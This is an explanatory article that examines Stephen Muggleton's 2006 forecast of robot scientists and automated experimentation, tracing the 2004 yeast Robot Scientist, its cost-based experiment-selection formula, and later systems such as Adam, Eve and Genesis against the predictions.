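# Stephen Muggleton's 2006 forecast of automated science

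## What did Muggleton forecast in 2006?

In March 2006, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton published a commentary, "Exceeding human limits", in *Nature* as part of a set of articles on what computing might do for science by 2020. He argued that science, especially biology, was outgrowing what people can conceptualise, and that machines would increasingly form hypotheses and run the experiments to test them. Two years earlier, Ross King, Muggleton and colleagues had already described the first robot scientist, a system that uses AI and laboratory robots to run repeated cycles of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation, and had tested it on yeast genes.

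Muggleton headed the Computational Bioinformatics Laboratory at Imperial College London. He specialised in inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces hypotheses as logical rules, using background knowledge that people have stated beforehand. One such rule might be that a molecule is probably toxic if it has one chemical group attached to another. A chemist can read, question and test a rule like this, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers. Much of the forecast follows from Muggleton's preference for machines that produce readable rules.

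### The workshop and the report

In July 2005 Microsoft Research Cambridge brought together over 30 scientists from 12 countries, including Muggleton, for three days in Venice to discuss where science was heading over the next fourteen years. Stephen Emmott of Microsoft Research chaired the group. The meeting and four more months of debate and drafting led to Microsoft's *Towards 2020 Science* (2006), a report on how computer science would change the other sciences, with a focus on biology. Microsoft launched the report on 22 March and said in its press release, *Computing to Accelerate New Era of Scientific Discovery* (2006), that the report had inspired the articles in the next day's issue of *Nature*.

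The 2006 commentary and the 2006 report were closely connected. Timo Hannay of Nature Publishing Group sat in the Venice group. Imperial College London's staff page, *Professor Stephen H. Muggleton*, lists a research chair with Microsoft Research in its title among Muggleton's posts between 2001 and 2012, and at the launch Microsoft promised 2.5 million euros for research in the areas the report covered. These ties don't count against the forecast, but they do mean that the people describing the future of automated science were also describing work they hoped to do, so it is hard throughout to separate prediction from research proposal.

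The chapter closest to the commentary is *Artificial Scientists*, by Muggleton and Klaus-Peter Zauner, who was a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. The following account is based on that chapter, Muggleton's other writings and a 2009 interview, not on a direct reading of the commentary.

### What "human limits" meant

Muggleton and Zauner wrote that forming and testing hypotheses had "already become unsustainable in the biological sciences without the aid of computers". They said the main cause was that scientists could not "conceptualise the breadth and depth of the relationships" in the data, including possible relationships that nobody had yet confirmed. They also mentioned the data's scale and rate of growth.

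The number of possible relationships in a dataset grows much faster than its volume. Yeast has roughly 6,000 genes, and a list of them fits in a small file. But those genes form about 18 million pairs and about 36 billion groups of three, any of which might interact. Faster disks and better databases help with the file, but they don't help a biologist think of the right hypothesis among the combinations.

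Accounts of the argument did not always keep this emphasis. *The Economist*, in a passage that the blog Nanopolitan's *New way of doing science?* (2006) reproduced that week, first said that the "data deluge" had made it unreasonable to expect people to spot the patterns, and then that people could not see how one large database related to another. Three years later, Muggleton told a journalist that scientists accepted automation because every field had large volumes of data. The chapter he signed is the better guide to what he meant, though the looser version also circulated from the start.

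The other limit was speed, since a person who has to read each result before the next experiment is chosen slows the work down. Muggleton and Zauner expected automated experimentation to collect data sets that limits on money, time and "human bandwidth" would ordinarily rule out. They gave the example of a robot in the deep sea or on another planet, which can send home only a fraction of what its sensors record. Because the robot has all the data, it is better placed than the scientists to pick the next measurement or decide when to stop.

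Neither limit implies a machine that is cleverer than people in general. A program can search a space of gene interactions too large for any biologist to survey and still be useless outside it. The word "exceeding" could be read as the broader claim, and in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Mackay (2009) asked Muggleton about the prospect of machines leaving scientists behind. Muggleton's evidence concerned a single task, choosing yeast experiments that achieved a given predictive accuracy at low cost. Mackay conceded that the machine's advantage lay "in one very specific area".

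### Five claims and a condition

Five statements in the chapter are definite enough to check later. The mildest is that scientists would increasingly make discoveries with machine learning that produces comprehensible hypotheses, meaning ones a person can read, understand and use. This already had some support in another chapter of the Microsoft report, where Muggleton and four co-authors listed cases in which inductive logic programming had found structural principles behind families of protein folds and had predicted the toxicity of small molecules. The forecast could still turn out only partly right, because machine learning might spread through science while the comprehensible kind stayed rare.

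The next claim concerns closed-loop experimentation, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without a person in between. In 2006, most machine learning in science was open loop, meaning that people gathered data, gave it to a program, looked at the output and decided what to do. Muggleton and Zauner knew of one earlier attempt to close the loop, in chemistry in the early 1990s, but it had only estimated chemical parameters. They had in mind a more complete loop, in which software would propose hypotheses to explain the observations and devise experiments that could disprove some of them, laboratory robots would carry out the experiments, and the results would feed the next round. The software would choose experiments through active learning, a form of machine learning in which the system decides what data to collect next so that each new measurement is as informative as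 possible. They wrote that this approach would "undoubtedly play an important role towards 2020".

Muggleton also expected automated science to move outside the laboratory. He predicted that within a decade, wireless networks would merge with sensors that each carry a small chemical laboratory on a chip, for large-scale environmental monitoring. Each sensor would hold only enough chemicals for a limited number of tests, and the network as a whole would control how they were used.

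Muggleton and Zauner's most concrete prediction was that over the next ten years "we might expect to see" the first microfluidic robot scientist. Microfluidic devices handle tiny volumes of liquid, thousands of times smaller than an ordinary droplet, in channels or chambers on a chip. Electrodes and optical sensors on the same chip can move the liquid and measure what happens in it, so a short sequence of reactions and the analysis of the product can take place in a space the size of a coin or less. Such experiments use very little material, which matters if a machine is to run many of them. The predicted robot would combine microfluidic chips with the learning software from King and Muggleton's team, both of which already existed in 2006.

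Muggleton forecast that miniaturisation would cut the cycle time, the time from choosing an experiment to having its result and choosing the next, from hours to milliseconds, and would make the outcomes more robust. This is the boldest of his five claims. The yeast experiments took up to 24 hours because the robot had to wait to see whether the yeast grew. Going from 24 hours to one millisecond is a speed-up of about 86 million times. A yeast cell needs about an hour and a half to divide even in good conditions, and a smaller chamber does not speed this up. A cycle cannot be shorter than its slowest step, so no chip could run growth experiments in milliseconds. Cycles that short are possible only when the thing under study is itself that fast, as some chemical reactions are.

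Muggleton seems to have relaxed the millisecond target fairly soon. The abstract of his 2008 Oxford talk, *Developing Robust Synthetic Biology Designs using a Microfluidic Robot Scientist*, gives the aim as a "sub-second" cycle, down from 24 hours. That would still be more than 86,000 times faster, but it allows a cycle up to a thousand times longer than a millisecond. The purpose had also narrowed to testing and revising designs in synthetic biology, the engineering of biological parts and devices. Two years into the ten-year forecast, the robot was still a plan.

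The last claim concerns the supply of chemicals that a fast robot needs for its experiments. Muggleton and Zauner suggested that "Chemical Turing machines" could automatically prepare a wide variety of compounds as experiments required them. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following fixed rules. A universal one can imitate any other if it has the right program on its tape. Muggleton and his co-authors described the chemical version in a chapter on molecular machines in the Microsoft report. It replaces the tape with a conveyor belt and the symbols with chemicals. The machine reads the next chemical on the belt, adds it to a reaction flask or takes something out, adjusts the temperature and moves on. The order of chemicals on the belt is the program, and a different order gives a different product.

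Muggleton's 2006 conference paper, *Towards Chemical Universal Turing Machines*, presents the Chemical Universal Turing Machine as a generalisation of the robot scientist. The machine would be able to simulate cells and could serve as the basis for programmable robots in chemistry and biology. "Universal" is meant in Turing's sense, which concerns computation, so a universal machine might still be unable to make every molecule, since many have no convenient recipe. One can check the more modest question of whether a robot scientist exists that makes its own compounds, under program control, inside its experimental loop.

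Muggleton attached a condition to these predictions. Mackay quotes him as writing in *Nature* that high-speed automation must not come "at the expense of human understanding and insight". Mackay does not name the article. It could be the 2004 *Nature* paper on the yeast robot, which Muggleton co-wrote, but the line fits the subject of the 2006 commentary and very probably comes from it. Because the condition is a demand rather than a prediction, later events could violate it but could not prove it false.

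It is also in tension with the claim about speed. A robot with a cycle of one millisecond would run 3.6 million experiments in an hour. Nobody could follow them one by one, so a person could examine only the hypotheses at the end. If those were unreadable, the scientist would have no way to rejoin the work. For Muggleton, then, comprehensible hypotheses were a convenience of his favourite method, but they were also what made the rest of the programme acceptable.

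### Dates, directions and the roadmap

The five claims differ a great deal in how firmly Muggleton and Zauner put them and in whether they gave a date.

| Claim | Key wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists use machine learning that yields comprehensible hypotheses | "will increasingly" | None |
| Closed-loop experimentation becomes important | "will undoubtedly" | "towards 2020" |
| Someone builds the first microfluidic robot scientist | "might expect" | Within ten years, so by 2016 |
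| Cycle time falls from hours to milliseconds | "would be" | None of its own; depends on the microfluidic machine |
| A programmable chemical machine prepares the compounds | "could be" | None |

Only the prediction about the microfluidic robot has a real deadline. "Towards 2020" comes from the report's title and indicates a general direction more than a year by which something must have happened. The less specific claims are also worded more confidently. The forecast uses "will" when predicting that something would grow or matter, which is hard to get wrong, but switches to "might", "would" and "could" when it names a device or a figure. A fair assessment should therefore give little credit for the safe claims and avoid treating the hedged ones as promises.

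Emmott and his co-editor Stuart Rison opened *Towards 2020 Science* by saying that fourteen years is a long time and that they were not attempting "to predict or 'forecast'" the future. The group repeated the point in its conclusions, but in the next sentence described the report as including "what we expect to occur", which is hard to distinguish from a forecast. The disclaimer partly excuses omissions, because the group set out to describe what computing could contribute to certain problems, not to foresee everything. It applies less to *Artificial Scientists*, because that chapter used the words "will undoubtedly" and the editors stated that each chapter reflected the views of its named authors alone.

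The group's draft roadmap, a one-page chart of milestones in *Towards 2020 Science*, has several entries on automated experiments. The least ambitious are the spread of active learning through the sciences and a "proof of concept of autonomous experimentation". The "artificial scientist" is more ambitious, and the most ambitious entry has scientists using automated experimentation and sophisticated sensor networks "routinely to undertake otherwise impossible experiments". This is stronger than the forecast in the chapter, where automated experimentation would only be important. But the roadmap is a looser forecast, because its entries are a selection of things "either underway, expected or required", with no indication of which is which. The group also left out the links between entries, so the chart does not show how a proof of concept would turn into routine use.

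The Chemical Universal Turing Machine also appears on the roadmap, with a larger role than in *Artificial Scientists*, where it supplies compounds to a robot. On the roadmap it is a new kind of laboratory on a chip that enables fast experiments, "hypothesis formulation and concept formation", in effect a whole robot scientist in one device. Muggleton and his co-authors were more cautious in the chapter on molecular machines, where they wrote that the idea still needed research "to establish its viability".

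## How did the 2004 Robot Scientist work, and did it outperform people?

The yeast robot was Muggleton's main evidence for the 2006 forecast. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) tested it on a problem biologists had already solved.

Yeast makes three aromatic amino acids, phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, through a branching series of chemical reactions. An enzyme drives each reaction, and one or more genes encode each enzyme. The team told the robot which reactions take place but not which gene encodes which enzyme. The robot had to work this out by growing strains of yeast that each lacked one gene.

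The method works because a missing enzyme breaks the series. The strain fails to grow on a basic medium that is enough for normal yeast, but it may recover if given a chemical from beyond the break. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain without the gene YPR060C, which is helped by adding prephenate but not chorismate. Since the pathway turns chorismate into prephenate, the missing gene probably encodes the enzyme for that step. Phenylpyruvate comes later in the pathway but does not help, because it leads only to phenylalanine and leaves the cell without tyrosine.

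### Generating the hypotheses

Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues (2001), in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics to discover the function of genes*, described the software three years before the robot's results appeared. They wrote the pathway in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. Each reaction is a fact that lists an enzyme, the chemicals going in and the chemicals coming out. To predict growth, the program starts with the chemicals in the cell and the medium, then repeatedly adds the products of every reaction whose ingredients are all present until nothing new appears. If the final list includes all three amino acids, the strain should grow. To simulate the loss of a gene, the program removes a reaction and repeats the calculation.

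The model is a crude picture of a cell. It records only whether a chemical is present or absent, and leaves out quantities, reaction speeds and controls on when an enzyme is active. Building it also took a fair amount of human work, as Bryant and colleagues started from a public map of the pathway and corrected its errors and filled its gaps by hand.

The model predicts growth from genes by deduction, but the robot had to work back from growth to genes. This is abduction, the inference of a fact that would explain an observation. Inductive logic programming does this by searching for a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, logically implies the observations. In most of its earlier scientific uses, such as the work on toxicity, the hypotheses and observations were about the same thing, but here the observations were about growth and the hypotheses were about enzymes. Progol,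 a program Muggleton had developed, connected the two by working backwards through the model's rules to the missing fact. It output a single line stating that a certain gene encodes the enzyme for a certain reaction.

Several hypotheses usually fit the results so far, and Progol assigns each a probability based on a score. The score rises with the number of growth defects the hypothesis explains, and falls with its length and the number of defects it wrongly predicts. Each extra point doubles the hypothesis's probability before Progol rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

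### Choosing the next experiment

ASE-Progol, short for Active Selection of Experiments with Progol, chose the experiments. If every trial cost the same, the best one would be a trial for which half the hypotheses predict one result and half predict the other, since either result would eliminate half of them. But the nutrients differed enormously in price, so a good strategy had to weigh what a trial would reveal against what it cost. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* includes a price list for the 2004 experiment, which gives anthranilate a relative cost of 10 and phosphoenolpyruvate one of 9,375.

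The ideal solution would compare every possible sequence of trials and results, and choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody has a method that solves all cases quickly as the number of trials and hypotheses grows. ASE-Progol therefore takes a random sample of the possible trials, gives each an approximate score, and selects the trial with the lowest:

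Expected cost ≈ C + p × M × J₁ + (1 − p) × M × J₂

C is the cost of the trial itself and M is the mean cost of the other available trials. The probability of a positive result, meaning that the strain grows differently from normal yeast, is p. The program gets p by adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict such a result. J₁ and J₂ estimate how many more trials it would take to single out one hypothesis after a positive or a negative result. For either group of survivors,

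J = −Σ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

The formula for J comes from information theory. Finding the right one of eight equally likely hypotheses takes three yes-or-no trials, because each trial can at best halve the number left and 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. More generally, a hypothesis with probability p(h) takes about −log₂ p(h) trials to identify. The brackets round the logarithm down, which rounds the number of trials up because the logarithm is negative. J is the average number of trials over the surviving hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

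Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. One trial costs 10 but separates only one hypothesis from the other three. Another costs 30 and splits the four into two pairs. The remaining trials cost 50 on average.

| Trial | Its own cost | Expected cost of later trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits 1 to 3 | 10 | ¼ × 50 × 0 + ¾ × 50 × 2 = 75 | 85 |
| Splits 2 to 2 | 30 | ½ × 50 × 1 + ½ × 50 × 1 = 50 | 80 |

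The more expensive trial is the better choice because it saves more than its extra cost later. After each result, the calculation rescales the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1. Bryant and colleagues left this step implicit, but it is needed because they defined the cost as zero when only one hypothesis remains, and without rescaling it would be above zero.

The margin in this example depends on the rounding. Separating three equally likely hypotheses takes one trial a third of the time and two trials otherwise, or about 1.67 on average, but the formula counts it as 2. If each later trial costs exactly 50 and can split the survivors as needed, the average total cost of starting with the cheap trial is 72.5, which makes it the better choice. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2024), in *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, print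 the formula without the rounding, which gives the cheap trial a score of about 69. If the cheap trial had cost 25 instead of 10, the even split would be the better choice under all three calculations. ASE-Progol's rule is a sensible approximation, but it can pick the wrong trial when two options are close.

Once ASE-Progol had chosen an experiment, the laboratory robot mixed the strain with the medium, and the software discarded any hypotheses that the yeast's growth or lack of growth contradicted. The cycle then repeated, so the decisions formed a closed loop. The only manual job was carrying the plates to and from an incubator, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robot scientist outperforms humans in lab* (2004). King's team later described the machine as "semiautomated" in the *Supporting Online Material* for a 2009 paper on its successor, Adam.

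### Costs, days and accuracy

The pathway involves 16 genes, but the team worked with only the 8 whose removal stopped yeast from growing on the basic medium. Yeast can still grow without some of the others because it has spare copies, such as the three genes for one of the enzymes. The team could obtain 9 of the pathway's 22 chemicals as nutrients. Adding these singly or in pairs gives 45 media, or 360 possible experiments across the 8 strains.

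The robot could run one experiment on each of four strains every two days, which allowed about six hours for preparation and at least 24 for growth. Aberystwyth University estimated that all 360 experiments would take more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds would be enough for most of the genes, so the team limited the trial to five rounds, or ten days.

King and colleagues compared ASE-Progol with two simpler strategies, one that always took the cheapest experiment not yet done and one that chose at random. ASE-Progol's costs were 3 times lower than those of the cheapest-first strategy and 100 times lower than those of random choice. The threefold saving is the better evidence that ASE-Progol chose experiments intelligently, because almost any strategy that took prices into account would beat random choice by a wide margin. Nine of the 45 media contain phosphoenolpyruvate,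 a dose of which costs more than 900 times as much as a dose of anthranilate, and five random experiments on one gene have about a 69% chance of including it at least once.

The earlier simulation casts doubt even on that saving. In 2001 Bryant and colleagues ran ASE-Progol without any yeast. They removed the links between genes and enzymes from the model and used the complete model to supply the result of every trial. ASE-Progol reached 80% accuracy in 4 simulated days, while random choice took 6 and cheapest-first took 10. At around 88% accuracy, it again cost less than random choice, by a factor of about 100,000. But cheapest-first cost less than ASE-Progol. Bryant and colleagues reported this in their results, yet wrote in their conclusion that the results supported a cost advantage over both rivals.

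The two tests differed in the nutrients and number of trials they allowed. The simulation permitted up to three nutrients at a time, and Bryant and colleagues let cheapest-first run for more trials than the other strategies because its trials cost so little. Either difference might explain why the ranking changed. The threefold saving was therefore found under one set of prices and rules, and a different laboratory might not achieve it.

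The advantage in time is probably of more practical value. The 2001 calculation counted the cost of chemicals but not labour. The difference between 4 days and 10 would matter to a laboratory that pays salaries or wants its robot for other work.

Bryant and colleagues also defined accuracy narrowly, as how well the surviving hypotheses predicted growth, averaged over all of them, rather than how many genes the program had matched to the right enzyme. Two hypotheses that predict the same growth on every available medium score equally well, even if one is false. This mattered in 2004 because the nine nutrients could narrow only three of the eight genes to a single enzyme. The other five kept between two and four candidates each, and for the gene YGL026C the robot could not have got below four with the chemicals it had. However, a few genes contribute to more than one enzyme, so some of the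 remaining candidates were correct.

### The comparison with nine graduates

In 2001, Bryant and colleagues wanted to compare the software with experts but had no record of expert decisions. By 2004 the team had run what it called initial trials with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage that Craven quotes from the *Nature* paper, the team reported "no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance" in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. In the abstract, King and colleagues called the robot's strategy "competitive with human performance", and Muggleton and Zauner used the same phrase in *Towards 2020 Science*.

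In 2009 Muggleton made a stronger claim, telling Mackay that the robot's strategy had beaten the two automated alternatives and "also outperformed humans given the same task". The first half of his sentence was about the lowest cost for a given accuracy, so he may have meant that the robot spent less than the graduates, not that it needed fewer rounds.

The evidence on cost is mixed. Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work*, a news report from the day the paper came out, said the robot matched the graduates' results with fewer experiments and at lower cost. But Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, described the two as comparable in both cost and number of trials. The 2004 paper's abstract probably settles the question, because King and colleagues wrote that their strategy "significantly outperforms"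 cheapest-first and random choice, and in the same sentence called it only competitive with people. They would almost certainly have reported a significant win over people if they had found one. The team showed a tie in 2004, and Muggleton later overstated the result.

The robot's tie with the best of nine people suggests that it did better than a typical member of the group. But with only nine people, a real difference in either direction could easily have failed to reach significance. The nine were also graduates, some in computer science, rather than specialists in yeast metabolism.

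### What a rediscovery could show

Testing the machine on a problem with a known answer was reasonable because the team could check the hypotheses after every round and compare the strategies on equal terms. Because the experiments used real yeast, they also showed that the cycle worked outside a simulation. Adam later repeated the task without the manual steps and did slightly better, so the result does not depend on one machine.

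The test could not show that the robot was able to discover anything. King's team wrote in the *Supporting Online Material* that the task started from a "known correct" model. Each hypothesis filled one gap, of a kind the team had specified, in an otherwise correct pathway. The robot could not propose a new reaction or detect that the model was wrong. If the model had been wrong, an unexpected result might have led the software to reject the true hypothesis. King told Scientific American that the problems were "relatively simple" and that the robot had worked under the team's supervision.

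A more serious mismatch is that the 2006 forecast was about relationships too numerous for people to conceptualise, while the robot's problem was small. Aberystwyth University's list for the pathway has 18 entries for enzymes. If each is a possible answer for a gene, five yes-or-no experiments that each halve the candidates are enough to find the right one, since they can distinguish 32 possibilities. The graduates showed that people can manage a problem of that size. The robot supported the claim that a machine could choose and run experiments, but it was hardly evidence that machines could do so where people could not.

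The method was also hard to scale up. When King's team moved on to the whole of yeast metabolism, they found generating hypotheses purely by logic too inefficient and instead searched for similar genes in other organisms. Muggleton kept working on the logical approach. In 2024, Ai and colleagues applied it to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes and 2,719 reactions, which they estimated was about 90 times the size of the yeast problem. They made growth predictions 170 times faster by converting the logic into operations on tables of ones and zeros. Their program recovered gene functions that they had deleted from the model, and the nutrients cost a tenth as much as when experiments were chosen at random.

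The larger search brings the method much closer to the scale in the forecast. But like Bryant and colleagues in 2001, Ai and colleagues used simulated results and had the program recover facts they had removed. They chose the problem partly because the *E. coli* model is known to make wrong predictions about real bacteria. Finding those errors would take real experiments, and in 2024 Ai and colleagues had not yet connected the program to a laboratory robot.

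## Which predictions about laboratory robots came true?

The prediction about closed-loop experimentation came true most clearly, but it was also a safe one. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), King's team commissioned Adam, the fully automated successor to the 2004 machine, at the end of 2005. The hardware was therefore in place a few months before Muggleton and Zauner's chapter appeared. In March 2006, it was still unknown whether such a machine could discover anything new.

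### Adam, Eve and the search for explanations

Adam looked for the genes behind "locally orphan" enzymes, which biologists know yeast has but cannot match to a gene. Its software searched other organisms for genes that encode the same enzyme, then searched yeast for genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis. To test one, Adam grew normal yeast and a strain without the gene, each with and without a nutrient within two reactions of the enzyme, and checked whether the nutrient changed the growth of the two strains differently. Each of these four combinations filled 24 wells of a 96-well plate. Adam needed that many repeats because biologists had already found most of the deletions with obvious effects, and only small differences in growth were left to detect.

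King, Rowland and colleagues reported in *The Automation of Science* (2009) that Adam had generated 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and that its experiments had confirmed 12. According to Sparkes and colleagues, the team verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Those six are good evidence that the method works, but they also make the discoveries look less new, since published experiments already pointed to some of the same answers.

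The three conclusions the team checked by hand all concerned one enzyme that helps fungi make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had studied it since the 1950s. Starting from a single rat gene, Adam found three similar genes in yeast, and its growth experiments were consistent with all three encoding the enzyme. One database already listed this function for the first gene. The databases listed a different function for the second and none for the third. The result was modest, but people had overlooked the third gene in particular.

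Adam also probably made at least one mistake. It concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, after all 11 nutrients it tried affected growth as predicted. However, other biologists had good evidence that the gene helps control other enzymes, which could explain the same results. Adam's model included no control mechanisms, so the software could not generate this explanation, however many nutrients it tested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes more generally that people had engineered Adam's model, tests, search space and hardware in advance.

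Adam used a simpler method than ASE-Progol to choose its experiments on the new genes. It picked nutrients that were in stock and close to the enzyme in the model. The team demonstrated repeated cycles mainly by rerunning the old amino acid problem. Adam's support for the forecast therefore comes from two problems, since it made new findings on one but best showed a fully automatic loop on the other.

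The most practical objection to Adam was its cost. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* quotes King as saying that if the team had spent the same money on human biologists, Adam "probably wouldn't turn out to be the cost-effective option". He compared it to the first cars, which were a worse investment than horses. Sparkes and colleagues repeated the concession a year later, and added that people were still better at noticing physical faults such as a flawed or misplaced plate. His comparison shows only that an expensive prototype can have cheap successors, not that Adam would.

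King's second robot, Eve, screened possible drugs. Sparkes and colleagues described a plan for Eve to test compounds from its library until it had enough promising ones, then retest those. It would then use machine learning to relate the compounds' chemical structure to their effect and choose what to test next. The library held 14,400 compounds and Eve could screen over 10,000 a day, so testing them all would have taken less than two days. Choosing compounds intelligently matters more with the libraries of large drug companies, where screening a million compounds at the same rate would take 100 days.

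Eve's best-known result is that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need, including in drug-resistant parasites. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), in *Genesis*, call this Eve's most significant discovery. They also report that Eve's selection of compounds outperformed standard screening in an economic model.

The team later returned to explanation with Eve. In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning* (2019), Coutant, Roper and colleagues used it to study how yeast switches from consuming sugar to alcohol. Tiukova and colleagues, who include King, say the resulting model outperformed the best earlier ones and added 92 genes and 1,048 interactions, increases of 45% and 147%. This work is closer than the 2004 experiment to the large webs of relationships that worried Muggleton. It is less clear how much the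 machine did alone, because the same paper describes the model as automatically developed in one place and semi-autonomously developed in another.

### Most robots look for a better recipe

A robot can choose and run experiments in a closed loop without explaining the results. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone and colleagues used a mobile robot in a Liverpool laboratory to search for a better catalyst for producing hydrogen from water with light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten features of the mixture, and found mixtures six times more active than those it started with. The search software used earlier results to choose each new batch, favoring untried mixtures that looked promising or whose performance was uncertain. It could learn that one ingredient helped and another did harm, but it did not generate hypotheses about why.

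Adam's loop was different in kind because it produced a statement about yeast that could be true or false. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces AI scientists back to Adam. He traces "self-driving laboratories", which mainly search or optimise, back to Eve. He told Robohub, in *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026), that most current systems optimise something, which is useful "but not necessarily science". *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 review, also found that optimisation was the most common use of these laboratories.

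By 2020 the forecast had a few successes, nearly all from King's team, if a closed loop has to test hypotheses, as Muggleton and Zauner intended. Counting every system that used active learning to choose experiments adds many more, though these came late in the period. King recalled that little happened for years after Adam, partly because funders became more conservative after the financial crisis, and that interest picked up mainly after 2017.

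By 2019, one such loop had run 100,000 experiments in its first year, according to Times Higher Education's *Robot era nears as machine conducts 100,000 experiments a year* (2019). It operated a towing tank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drags objects through water to study how they vibrate, and planned each follow-up from earlier results. The researchers wrote that a doctoral student in a similar laboratory would do no more than 1,000 experiments in about five years, and called their approach a potential paradigm shift.

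Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the magazine that he was "very suspicious of all papers that suggest paradigm shifts". He said that only later generations could judge whether a paradigm had shifted, and that the reality was often just more solid work. He was talking about the towing tank, not Adam, but his point applies to any robot whose main achievement is the number of experiments it has run. A hundred thousand measurements may settle a question or may only add points to a curve. King was impressed that the tank chose its experiments instead of running them at random, but he didn't expect robots to replace scientists in the foreseeable future. He saw computers as complementing people's skills, and in 2026 he still thought that a person with AI did better science than either alone.

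By the end of 2026, closed loops had spread well beyond a few demonstrations. King's survey lists uses in catalysts, materials, drug discovery, chemical processes and protein engineering, and he told Robohub that closed-loop automation had "sort of transformed early-stage drug design". Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, describes a project in which a language model designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *A mobile robotic process chemist* (2026) reports yields and purity that match a human chemist's, and estimates that a robot working around the clock with several reactors could run 12 times as many reactions a week.

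These figures describe individual machines, so they do not show what share of laboratories work this way. But the machines are used in enough fields to call the prediction right. It was true of a few fields in 2020 and is true more generally in 2026, provided that "important" does not mean "usual" and the loop does not have to include an explanation.

### The microfluidic robot scientist missed its date

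Muggleton expected the first microfluidic robot scientist by 2016. On a loose definition, one appeared in 2007 at his own university, Imperial College London. *Intelligent routes to the controlled synthesis of nanoparticles* (Krishnadasan et al., 2007) describes a microfluidic reactor connected to a spectrometer and a search program. Without human intervention, the program changed the temperature and the flow of the ingredients until the reactor produced particles that glowed strongly at a chosen colour. But the program only tried to improve a single score calculated from each result. It did not form hypotheses, as the 2004 software had, so it did not meet Muggleton's standard for a robot scientist.

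King's team did not regard the prediction as fulfilled either. In 2010, Sparkes and colleagues cited Muggleton's 2006 commentary for the idea that chips "may soon" link small biological experiments to automated discovery, and said they looked forward to this development.

Zauner, Muggleton's co-author on the chapter, tried to build something closer to the original idea at Southampton. *Enabling the Discovery of Computational Characteristics of Enzyme Dynamics* (Jones, Lovell and colleagues, including Zauner, 2012) describes a prototype chip that mixes chemicals in droplets of 157 billionths of a litre, roughly 10,000 times less than a standard laboratory sample. A single vacuum pump pulls all the liquids through, which avoids buying a separate pump for each liquid at up to £2,000 apiece. The first target was an enzyme whose activity changes how much ultraviolet light the droplet absorbs,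 so a cheap sensor can follow the reaction.

The Southampton software kept several rival hypotheses, each a curve describing how the enzyme responds to its surroundings. When a measurement fell outside a curve's 95% error range, the software made two new hypotheses, one that treated the measurement as a mistake and one that changed the curve to fit it. It then looked for experiments for which the hypotheses' predictions differed most. This approach made it less vulnerable than the 2004 robot to a single false result. The curves describe the enzyme's behaviour without giving its cause. In 2012 the chip and the software were still components of a system that the team hoped would become fully autonomous.

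The strongest microfluidic systems for automated cycles of experiments in the following years were in chemistry. Epps and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Chemist*, used a flow reactor and machine learning to find recipes for eleven kinds of light-emitting nanocrystal within 30 hours. The later AlphaFlow system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to optimise reactions in flowing liquid. These systems confirmed Muggleton's view that small volumes and active learning work well together. However, they did so by optimising recipes and reactions, and none of this work amounts to a microfluidic version of the 2004 Robot Scientist by 2016.

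Genesis, King's third robot, is the closest match to the prediction. According to Vanderbilt University's *Wikswo VIIBRE team on track to build third generation self driving lab* (2022), King recruited Vanderbilt's John Wikswo in 2020 to build it from an earlier device called the MicroFormulator. The design has 1,000 computer-controlled micro-bioreactors in a microfluidic system. Each can work as a chemostat, a vessel in which a steady flow of fresh medium keeps the yeast growing at a chosen rate. Most biology laboratories have fewer than ten chemostats. Genesis would measure about 100 small molecules inside the cells and the activity of about 6,000 genes, whereas the 2004 machine recorded only growth.

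In 2024 Tiukova and colleagues reported that Genesis had an initial system of 12 bioreactors working at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, 1.2% of the planned number. They still had to build a unit of 48, combine 21 such units and connect them fully to the measuring instruments. The mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by mass, had processed yeast samples from other cultures. The hypothesis software had produced 2,094 candidate improvements to a model of yeast metabolism. The team assessed these mainly against existing data and simulations.

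Genesis was still under construction two years later. Gower, Korovin and colleagues kept the phrase "we are building" when they revised *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2024) in February 2026, and King told Robohub in April that the team was trying to scale up its experiments. The table of representative systems in King's survey includes Adam and Eve but not Genesis.

A March 2026 study from King's group, *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (Bjurström, Gower and colleagues), gives some idea of what remains to be done. The researchers grew the yeast on Eve to test a hypothesis they had chosen themselves, that a particular gene might regulate respiration. The data gave the hypothesis some support. But two computer models predicting whether the activity of particular genes would rise or fall were right at most 23%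 of the time, and the logical model only 2%. More bioreactors would produce more data for correcting such models, but a robot that relies on a poor model may choose its experiments badly.

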